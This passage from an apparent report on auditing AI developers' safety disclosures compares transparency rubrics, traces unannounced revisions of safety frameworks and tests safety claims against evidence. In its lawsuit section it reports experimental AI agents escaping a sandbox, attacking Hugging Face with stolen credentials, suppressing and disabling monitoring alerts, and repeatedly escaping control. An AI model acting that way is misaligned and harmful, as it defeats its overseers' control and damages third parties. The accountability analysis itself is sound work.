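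| Who checked it | A named outside party, or a statement that there was none | "Outside experts", who may never have seen the result | 0 |
| Known limits | A particular weakness of this test | A disclaimer that is true of every test | 0 |

The total is a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on item $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. With equal weights, the passage scores 40%. Two other sets of weights are just as easy to defend:

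| Priority | Version | Threshold | Result | Checker | Limits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Publishing results | 10% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 65% |
| Letting others verify them | 15% | 15% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 25% |

The same five sentences can score anywhere from 25% to 65%, depending on how the items are weighted. A scorer who sets the weights after reading the cards can therefore raise or lower a company's score, perhaps without meaning to. Scorers should set the weights before reading the cards and publish the item scores so that readers can try their own weights.

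Weights can also change the order of real companies. Stelling and colleagues weight four dimensions equally: how a developer identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. Anthropic comes first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. But Anthropic's lead depends on governance, where it scores 49% to OpenAI's 35%. If governance counted for 15% instead of 25%, and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 32%. The gap between these two and most of the field depends much less on the weights. Cohere, for instance, scores lower than both on every dimension, so no weighting would put it ahead of either.

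None of the three totals accounts for the invented card's bigger problem, the tests it leaves out, because all of them score a test that the company chose to report. If the passages on the other two reported tests are equally informative, the card earns 6 out of 15 points, which is still 40%. But the policy requires five tests, so the maximum should be 25 points and the score 24%. A developer that reported only its most flattering test, in perfect detail, would score 100% if the maximum covered only reported tests and 20% if it covered all required tests. To measure omission, the scorer has to take the list of tests from the standard rather than the card.

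### Four published rubrics

Stelling's and Wan's teams have produced two of the four main rubrics for scoring AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes the third, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), twice a year. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) presents the fourth and automates the scoring.

| Rubric | What it covers | Items and weights | Who scores | Can the developer respond? |
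|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues | 13 companies and their main models | 100 items, one point each | Two researchers separately, who then settle disagreements | Yes, after seeing a draft score |
| Framework assessment, by Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria in four equal dimensions | One researcher per criterion, then two reviewers | No such step described |
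| AI Safety Index, by the Future of Life Institute | Nine companies | 37 indicators in six equal domains, with no fixed weights inside a domain | Seven outside experts | Through a survey before grading |
| AI Transparency Atlas, by Mamirov and colleagues | 50 models | Eight sections, with safety evaluation worth 25% and critical risk 20% | Three language models, by majority vote | No such step described |

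The transparency index has the most careful procedure. Two researchers separately scored all 1,300 combinations of company and item and agreed on 89.4% of them. That corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.75, if each researcher awarded points about as often as the draft scores suggest. Each company then had a week to send a first reply, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified or updated their disclosures on 18.9 items, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. The average final score was 40.69, so nearly a quarter of it came from this stage.

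Some of those points corrected oversights by the scorers, and others rewarded companies for disclosing more. Both are good outcomes, but as a result the score partly measures how much effort a company put into the exercise. The three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer and AI21 Labs, had all prepared their own reports. Wan and colleagues compiled the reports for six companies that hadn't, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for the lowest score at 14.

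Giving every item one point implicitly weights each topic by its number of items. The index has 20 items about training data, nine about computing power and its environmental impact, five about risks and five about how to reduce them. This is reasonable for a general measure of transparency, but someone who wants to know what developers disclose about safety should use the scores on the relevant items rather than the total.

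The steep drop from the 2024 average of 58 reflects both harder questions and less disclosure. Only nine of the 100 items are unchanged from the previous edition, and several of the new ones are deliberately stricter. But in 2025 AI21 Labs also stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training, which it had disclosed in 2024. A scorer who wants to track a company over time should keep a core of items fixed and report the score on those items separately.

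Stelling and colleagues' criteria are much more closely related to safety. The companies' scores for committing to share safety evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%, the widest spread of any criterion discussed here. Anthropic scored 77% for promising summaries to the public and staff, among others, and disclosure to government entities. OpenAI and Microsoft scored 64%, and Google DeepMind scored 43% for "aiming" to inform authorities in certain cases. None of the 12 companies committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so all scored 0% for that.

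These figures apply to particular versions of the frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, so its 34% doesn't apply to the current policy. SaferAI helped the technology company G42 write its framework, which then came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, and they publish a quotation and a reason for every score, so readers can check whether G42's was too generous.

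For the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave its experts a file of evidence on each company, and each expert graded the domains in their field from A to F, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades but keeps the individual ones confidential, so nobody outside can measure how far the experts agreed. The method does let an expert decide that one alarming fact outweighs ten routine disclosures, which a fixed formula can't do.

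| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D− |

The top five companies are the same five that returned the institute's survey. Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer questions about them, but answering also gives the experts more evidence, and taking part is itself one of the ten indicators of information sharing. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could disclose everything and still disagree with the call, so an auditor measuring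 omission should leave that indicator out.

The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own experts did the grading. If both organisations mark a framework down for the same gap, their findings are therefore not fully independent.

### How the Atlas scores a model for six cents

Human scoring is slow. The 2025 transparency index took its team a year, while Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models for less than $3 in total. They first read the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about usage appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. A scorer who searches for a heading such as "Limitations" will therefore report many omissions when the information is actually under another heading.

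Their rubric draws on the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires and on an earlier edition of the transparency index. They describe it as having eight sections and 23 subsections, although the published table of weights has 36 rows. For each model, the pipeline works like this:

1. It takes one subsection, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and generates search queries for it.
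2. A commercial search service, Perplexity, returns passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and other public pages, with links to the sources.
3. Three language models each read the passages and label the disclosure "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent".
4. The majority label wins.
5. When every subsection has a label, the pipeline converts the labels to points and adds them up using the weights.

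The biggest gap was in what developers disclose about deceptive behaviour by their models. The subsection on this topic is worth four points per model, so 50 models could lose at most 200 points, and they lost 148. They lost 124 of 200 points on hallucinations and 116 of 200 on child safety.

Some of the weights are odd. Red-teaming results are worth one point, the same as the developer's name, while a description of the model's architecture is worth four. No row covers who checked the results. Mamirov and colleagues don't say how many points "mentioned" earns, or what happens when the three models choose three different labels, so nobody could recalculate a score from the paper alone.

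A more serious gap is that they report no accuracy figure and didn't compare the pipeline's labels with those of human readers. They call the pipeline validated because it ran on many types of model, which shows that it produces scores but not that the scores are right. The majority vote offers limited protection because all three language models read the same search results. If the search misses a passage on page 140 of a model card, all three will label the disclosure "absent", and the developer will lose points for something it published.

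Wan and colleagues ran a comparison that suggests how often this happens. They built a search agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 to look for disclosures by the six companies that hadn't submitted reports, while team members searched by hand. On average, the agent found more than the people on 13 items per company, and the people found more on eight. The agent did best on information scattered over many pages, such as usage policies. It did worst on information that required close reading of a few long documents, which is how most safety disclosures appear. It also returned passages that only looked relevant, and recognizing them often took an expert.

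That agent used a 2025 model, and later models probably miss less. But the comparison still supports having both software and people search, and having people decide what counts. An "absent" label especially needs a human check before publication, because the company can disprove a wrong one by citing a single page.

Labelling seems to be the more reliable of the two steps. In *ES-Trace*, people and a language model scored disclosures using the same written questions, and the people didn't see the model's answers. On 80 disclosures that two people scored separately, their scores were identical 79% of the time, and the model matched them 69% of the time. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.87 between the two people and 0.80 between the model and the people. The difference in kappa wasn't statistically significant, though with so few disclosures the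 true gap could be as large as 0.19. *ES-Trace* covers a different subject, so its figures can't replace those missing from the Atlas, but the check was small enough that any auditor could repeat it.

### Points for mentioning a subject

xAI shows how far rubrics can diverge. It is in the group of companies that Mamirov and colleagues place at about 80%. It has 14 points out of 100 from Wan and colleagues, 16% from Stelling and colleagues, and an F from the Future of Life Institute. Part of the explanation is timing, since Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, whereas Mamirov and colleagues were working after xAI had published a model card for Grok 4.1. The rubrics also measure different things. A company can describe its model's refusals and dangerous abilities in a card, which suits the Atlas, while disclosing little about its training data and promising little in its framework.

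None of the four scores shows that what xAI published is true. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues warn that they assess whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good. A company could earn the points by defining a danger threshold precisely, but set it so high that no model would cross it before causing harm. A company could also break its commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

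Mamirov and colleagues recognise that developers may write to raise their scores. They argue that their pipeline resists this because it labels a superficial statement only "mentioned" and because three models vote on each label. The first point is fair, but the vote doesn't help much, since if one language model rates a padded section as detailed, the others probably will too.

Counting keywords is the crudest version of the same mistake. When Chae and colleagues searched the documentation of 500 popular open models for safety terms, the count depended mostly on the developer. Cards from Meta and Google had many terms, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. When they grouped cards with similar text, several groups matched particular developers, which suggests that companies reuse their own templates and house style.

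A high keyword count could mean that Meta and Google test more than Alibaba does, or only that their templates are longer. A developer could raise the count on every card at once by adding a paragraph to the template. Headings are no better as evidence. About 75% of the 500 models had documentation with fields specifically for safety, but a developer can fill such a field with a general disclaimer.

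The invented passage about laboratory troubleshooting would score five out of five on a count of topics, because it mentions a version, a threshold, a result, outside experts and the limits of testing. It scored two on the rubric because each item required specific information, not just a mention of the topic.

People find it hard to score the quality of a disclosure consistently. In *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for software that writes documentation for AI models and datasets, two doctoral students rated the quality of 100 such documents from 1 to 5. They had detailed rubrics and practice examples, yet their ratings correlated at only 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and spacing. Wan and colleagues' researchers were much more consistent when scoring items that a company either satisfies or doesn't.

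A scorer can get some of the benefit of a quality rating by splitting quality into several such items. Two people may disagree about whether a threshold is adequate, but they can usually agree on whether the card gives the threshold as a number, explains why the developer chose that number, and names anyone outside the company who reviewed the choice. A developer with a bad threshold could still get all three points, but only by publishing the number, the reasons for it and a reviewer's name. An outside expert could then judge the threshold itself.

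## Finding changes that a developer did not announce

A developer whose model card leaves out two of the five tests its policy requires can either report those tests or rewrite the policy. If the new version requires only "appropriate biological testing", the same card no longer omits anything required, and a scorer who reads only that version won't know that the policy used to require more.

Companies often revise their safety frameworks, and many revisions are reasonable. But Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or weakened its promises. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks and measured how much of each revision a reader could learn from the developer's own account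 of it.

### Tracing a promise from one version to the next

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect every version of the framework, along with anything the developer published about each revision, and compute a hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
2. List every commitment in the earlier version.
3. Find the matching passage in the later version and code the commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. "Relocated" means that it survives only in a separate document or among non-binding recommendations. Then look for new commitments and code them as added.
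4. Pick out the material changes. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what happens after a given result.
5. For each material change, read only the developer's account and ask whether a reader would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account names the commitment, or a group that includes it, but not what happened to it, the change is partly announced. Otherwise it is silent.

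The hash matters because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most fixed typos or broken links, but Meta's replacement changed two commitments. One edit removed "match or" from the description of the models the framework covers, so models that only matched the existing frontier were no longer included. Old files can also disappear. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a companion document from its website, so readers can see the document's list of changes but can't check it against those versions. An auditor should save each document on the day it comes out.

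Zhu rates the strength of an obligation on a four-level scale. The top level is "must", "will", "commit to" and plain statements of practice ("we test every model"). The second is "intend", "aim" and "expect", the third is "may", "could" and "consider", and the lowest is "recommend" and "encourage". A search for weaker verbs is easy to automate, but it would miss most of the material changes, which affect a commitment's scope, the people responsible or the consequences.

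Suppose a developer had promised, "We will finish all five biological-weapons tests before release, and an outside laboratory will check the results." The new version reads, "We will finish our biological-weapons tests before release, and our safety team will check the results." Both promises still use "will", but they are weaker because the new version no longer specifies five tests or an outside check. If the developer's list of changes says "Updated our approach to biological testing", it has partly announced both changes. If the list says only "Removed the outside check on biological tests", the developer has announced the second change but not the first.

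With $M$ material changes, of which $P$ are partly announced and $S$ are silent, the two versions of the silent revision rate are:

$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{S + P}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{lenient rate} = \frac{S}{M}$$

### Anthropic's 86 changes

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with version 3.0. Zhu found 86 material changes. Anthropic had weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. Its account announced 28 of these changes, partly announced 31 and left 27 silent:

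$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{27 + 31}{86} = 0.67 \qquad\qquad \text{lenient rate} = \frac{27}{86} = 0.31$$

The table gives an example of each code, plus a relocated commitment.

| Code | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | What the account told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | Pause training if a model's abilities outrun the company's security | Delay as needed while Anthropic has a significant lead over competitors | The company was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments" |
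| Partly announced | Reassess a model fully after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (roughly, the scale of training) or six months of improvements | Publish a risk report every three to six months | The new schedule, but not the loss of the fourfold trigger |
| Silent | Keep a list of abilities that may need stronger safeguards | No such commitment | Nothing |
| Silent (relocated) | Plan independent audits of security | A more general statement in a separate compliance document | Nothing |

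The first row shows how broad the "announced" code can be. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite at length: tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. But the post never uses the word "pause". Williams and Freund, who are outside analysts, considered the pause important enough to mention in the summary of their review, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

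Under Zhu's rules, a change counts as announced if the account identifies a group of commitments and which way they moved. The phrase "more realistic unilateral commitments" therefore covers both the change to the pause promise and the dropped promise to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in some circumstances. A coder who expected the account to mention each promise would call both changes partly announced, which would raise the strict rate.

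Zhu's rule of ignoring employees who speak for themselves also works against the company. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as writing publicly that the old framework had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities. Someone who followed Anthropic's staff closely would have learned more about the revision than the rate suggests.

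### Seven developers compared

Seven of the 12 developers had published at least two versions, and six of those seven had published some account of the revisions that Zhu traced.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
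| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The seventh developer, xAI, published no account of any of its four revisions, which contain 88 material changes. The totals exclude xAI because no rate can be calculated without an account, so a ranking by rate would omit the developer that told its readers least. Counting all 88 changes as silent would raise the overall rates to 71% and 43%. One of these changes removed a numerical limit from xAI's framework. Under the December 2025 version, a model should give dishonest answers less than half the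 time on MASK, a test of honesty. The June 2026 version replaced this limit with a general statement about deciding whether risks are acceptable.

Google DeepMind also removed a number from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without a multiple or baseline years. DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, so Zhu coded the change as partly announced. Another edit to the same sentence may matter more. The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress, but the new one covers only a model that "has been used" that way, so a model now meets the threshold only after the acceleration has happened.

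In its beta framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing its models. Version 2 leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and OpenAI's 12-item list of changes does not mention this.

Across all seven developers, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them Meta's, so it doesn't show that the frameworks as a whole became weaker. It also counts a commitment as weakened if one part got weaker and another got stronger. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%.

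Developers were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of the weakened, removed or relocated commitments were silent changes, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. On the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears, at 33% and 30%. In their accounts, developers apparently point to both kinds of change about equally often, but are less likely to make clear that a commitment got weaker. The pattern holds in seven of the eight revisions, though four of those seven have only two to four strengthened commitments each.

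None of this establishes a motive. Zhu notes that the people who write the accounts may have championed the new measures, and may naturally write about those. The codes also describe only the public text. Stelling and colleagues observe that a company could simplify its framework while making its internal process stricter, or do the reverse.

### How much the rates depend on the coder

Zhu was the only human coder. The language models that helped with the first pass and did the independent rechecks were all versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies under study. The coding covered 710 commitments, and Zhu reread the 249 for which at least one of three repeat runs differed from the earlier codes.

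The coders agreed much better on what had changed than on whether the developer had announced it. Two further models each coded a sample of 50 commitments, and Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa. Alpha was 0.92 for both models on whether a commitment had become stronger, weaker or otherwise changed, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the change was announced, partly announced or silent. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

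Most of those disagreements were about which changes were only partly announced. This matters for the comparison of weakened and strengthened commitments, because partly announced changes account for nearly all of the gap between the two. Even so, the models' strict rates on the sample were 52% and 55%, not far from the 58% under Zhu's codes.

The lenient rate is less reliable than the strict rate. Zhu's rereading and the checks that followed lowered it from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. Most of the drop in the lenient rate comes from changes that Zhu first called silent and later decided the accounts did hint at. An auditor should publish both rates but put little weight on a lenient rate that only one person has coded.

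The rates also depend on the unit of counting. If a company rewrites a section that contains six commitments and describes the rewrite in one vague line, a coder could record one partly announced change or six. When Zhu counted sections instead of commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. This method favors developers, because a single announced change makes the whole section count as announced. If a section counts as silent when most of its changes are silent on the strict reading, the rate is 58%.

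Even if the 64% rate were perfectly reliable, we would not know whether it is unusual for a company's voluntary policies, because Zhu had no other industry to compare it with.

### Why a marked-up copy scores zero

A redline is a copy of the new version with every insertion and deletion marked. Zhu gives redlined revisions a silent rate of zero by definition, because a reader can find every change in the redline. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines. It has published them for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0.

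To check the count of zero, Zhu traced Anthropic's small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. All five are marked in the redline. Anthropic (2026) described the revision on the policy's version history page as two minor clarifications that didn't significantly change the policy's substance, plus some "smaller edits for style and clarity". Without the redline, readers would have only that entry and the list of changes inside the policy, and two of the five changes would count as silent on the strict reading and one on the lenient. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a change can be material under Zhu's definition and still be small.

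The zero doesn't mean that Anthropic explained its changes clearly. The redline of version 3.1 marks 15 passages, six of them purely editorial, and the reader has to work out which ones matter. For two of the five material changes, Anthropic published no statement of whether the commitment became stronger or weaker. A redline of version 3.0 would have been even harder to use, because Anthropic rewrote the whole document. Anyone with both versions can make a redline in a word processor. Publishing one saves readers some work, but it doesn't require the developer to admit that it weakened anything.

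### Monitors that watch for edits

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, runs a website called Watchtower that logs apparent violations of their policies and changes to them, including unannounced ones. In early 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had deleted from its website the voluntary safety commitments it made in 2023 at the urging of the Biden administration. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark responded that the company still intended to honour them. Readers learned of that intention only because the Midas Project had been monitoring the page.

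Watchtower can flag a change long before anyone has traced all the commitments in a framework. It can't show what share of a company's changes went unannounced, though, because it has no count of all the changes, announced ones included. A company with ten entries may simply have revised its policies more often than a company with two, or attracted more attention. The project also hasn't published a test of whether two people would log the same edits. Open Terms Archive, a similar monitor, tracks the policies of large technology companies. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) used it to show that these companies collected more data for AI training during 2025. An auditor could use such monitors to learn that a document has changed, then trace its commitments to find out how much the developer disclosed.

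Developers have said little about unannounced changes. Gallagher's article includes responses from OpenAI, Google and xAI, but those are about whether the companies followed their frameworks. No developer seems to have replied publicly to Zhu's figures.

OpenAI's next revision of its framework will be a good test of the method. Constantin reported in August that the company was rewriting it (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Anyone who wants to trace the changes will need a saved copy of version 2, preferably both the April 2025 file and the slightly corrected one that replaced it in June without a new version number.

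### The case for listing every change

California and the EU already require developers to explain revisions, but a company can explain why it rewrote a framework without saying which promises it changed. Zhu therefore proposes that developers list every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens a promise, in a form readers can check against the text.

Meta's list of changes shows that an entry can be short and still make the change clear: "High threshold measure changed from 'Do not release' to 'Deploy with mitigations.'" Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve, but described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which could mean either more or less often.

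The statistical evidence for lists is weaker than these examples suggest. Revisions that came with an itemised list had a strict rate of 61%, compared with 70% for those described only in prose, a difference that could easily be chance. Accounts with more items tended to have lower rates (a rank correlation of −0.58), but with only eight revisions this could also be chance. The correlation shrinks to −0.13 after dividing the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover. Developers' current lists leave out too much to help a great deal, and Zhu's proposal depends on the list being complete.

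A developer would still decide which changes were material, and might leave out the embarrassing ones. Publishing a redline with the list would let readers catch omissions, and the list would save them from interpreting every edit. The extra work seems modest, since even Anthropic's 86 changes would fit in a table of several pages. Anthropic has promised to log all further changes to its policy, on its website and in the document. Its entry for version 3.1 would be closer to a full list if it also listed each of the "smaller edits".

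## Testing safety claims against evidence

A complete list of changes would show what a developer now promises, but neither the list nor a text score can show whether it keeps the promise. Suppose the heads of safety at two companies both answer the question about the five tests with "Yes, all five, about a week before." All five tests had finished at one company, but two were still running at the other. No matter how good its model is, a method that uses only the words must give both replies the same score, although one is false.

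Anyone who wants to show that a safety statement is false needs evidence from outside the text. Accounting researchers who studied deceptive earnings calls also needed outside evidence, and used companies' later corrections to decide which calls to label deceptive.

### From a statement to a verdict

The check has four steps:

1. Extract the claim. Copy the exact words, the speaker and the date, and split the statement if it makes more than one claim.
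2. Write down what would make the claim false, before looking at any evidence.
3. Find a record that someone made independently of the speaker.
4. Compare the dates and the scope of the record with those of the claim.

In the reply, the head of safety claims that all five tests had finished before the release and that they had finished about a week before it. A single test that ended after the release would make both claims false. If the last test ended three days before the release, the first claim is true and the second is doubtful.

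The best record would be a dated report from an outside laboratory that ran one of the tests. The company's own test logs come next, since staff created them before any reporter asked. A blog post that repeats the claim a month later adds no evidence. Admissions of failure are an exception to the preference for independent sources, because a company has little reason to invent a failure.

Most of the difficulty in checking a claim against a record comes from differences in date or scope. The log might list five finished tests on an earlier version of the model, or the company might have replaced one of the tests since the interview. In either case, the log isn't enough to confirm or refute the claim.

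Each claim gets one of four verdicts: contradicted by the evidence, supported by it, unresolved, or too vague to test. "We take biological risk extremely seriously" is too vague because no log could contradict it. A contradicted claim isn't necessarily deceptive, since showing deception also requires evidence of what the speaker knew.

Many safety claims may be too vague to test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that developers' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise for anyone to "verify" or "disprove". She is a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, but was writing in a personal capacity. She wants outside investigators to concentrate on producing new evidence about the risks instead of checking companies' claims. This is probably the right approach for the science, but a regulator usually has to assess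 a particular statement, and some statements are precise enough to check.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over statements of this kind. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it monitors its models robustly and tests them in secure "sandboxes", computing environments that isolate a model from the outside world.

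Their main evidence is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it days later.

The table applies the first three steps to the assurances and adds what a court or auditor would still need to establish.

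| Assurance, as the state paraphrases it | What would contradict it | Evidence the state cites | Still to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sandboxes are strong enough to stop models from breaking out and doing real damage | One escape that did damage | The attack on Hugging Face | Whether OpenAI put it so absolutely, and about this environment |
| Experiments ran with constant oversight | A period when nobody was watching | The days before OpenAI knew of the attack, and earlier signs that it allegedly missed or ignored | Whether OpenAI meant people or automated monitors |
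| Monitoring is robust | Hard to say, because "robust" sets no standard | The same | What OpenAI had said its monitors would catch, and how quickly |

The sandbox claim is the easiest to test because OpenAI has admitted the escape. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI itself announced the incident on 21 July and disclosed that its agent had escaped from the test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face presumably has its own records of the intrusion, and METR published an investigation in August.

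A bigger obstacle is that the state, in the opening paragraphs of the complaint, paraphrases OpenAI's assurances without quoting or dating them, so an auditor would first have to find the originals. The exact wording matters because a leak from one environment would disprove "Our environments prevent models from escaping" but not necessarily "We test our models in isolated environments."

Whether evidence contradicts a statement also depends on the statement's date and scope. A 2024 statement about OpenAI's sandboxes describes them as they were then, so an escape two years later doesn't show that the statement was false when OpenAI made it. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately removes them from models it is training or experimenting on. If so, an assurance about ChatGPT's safeguards could be accurate even though an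 experimental model without them attacked another company.

A disclosure OpenAI made in early October may be better evidence on the monitoring claim than the attack, because it bears directly on whether the monitoring worked. Boone reports that Bonta also cites this disclosure, which said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An auditor would still have to find out when the agents did this and compare it with the date of each assurance.

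The most striking number in the complaint is harder to use as evidence. The state's lawyers write that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The complaint gives only the state's account of that admission, and the passage doesn't define a loss of control or give the testing period or the number of test runs. An agent that ignores an instruction inside a sandbox might count as a loss of control, but it wouldn't contradict a claim that agents can't get out of the sandbox. If most of the 80 incidents were escapes, they would be strong evidence against that claim, regardless of the number of runs.

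OpenAI has publicly acknowledged the escape and the hack. California alleges that the assurances were misleading, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that it ignored warning signs. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but doesn't claim to know them at first hand. No court has made a finding on any of them.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He described an "extensive and transparent effort" since the incident, including technical and independent reports, and stronger safeguards. None of this addresses whether the earlier assurances were accurate, but scoring it as an evasion would be unfair because Boone doesn't give the question Pusateri was answering.

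Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. A defendant in a California civil case has 30 days after service to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer wasn't due before mid-December.

### The other state lawsuits

Eight other states had sued OpenAI a month earlier, on 14 October. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The suits are mostly about ChatGPT's effects on its users, but they also concern what OpenAI told the public. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, put the second complaint first in the headline of her announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, which accuses the company of misleading people about how safe its chatbot is.

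According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. This allegation will be harder to prove than an escape from a sandbox, because people can disagree about what is adequate. The states would be in a stronger position if they were challenging a statement that OpenAI had run a particular test before a particular release.

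The dates could matter in these cases as well. The Associated Press notes that all the alleged incidents may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that had stronger protections. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of those protections don't work as intended. That report is independent evidence about OpenAI's claims for the new version, but it can't show that an earlier statement about the old version was false.

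OpenAI's replies to the suits include claims that an auditor could try to check. OpenAI says its protections for young people are "industry-leading", which can be tested only against a stated comparison. It also says that its review of its misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident. California's complaint, filed a month later, describes "similar attacks" on other organisations. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant that the other attacks were less severe, so an interviewer should ask what "close" means and how many less severe incidents there were.

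Florida's Attorney General sued first, in June, alleging that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. PPC Land (2026) reports that the ten counts include deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation. Fraudulent misrepresentation is much harder to prove, because the state has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false. A deceptive practices claim depends on how the statement would affect a reasonable consumer.

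### What the law requires beyond vagueness

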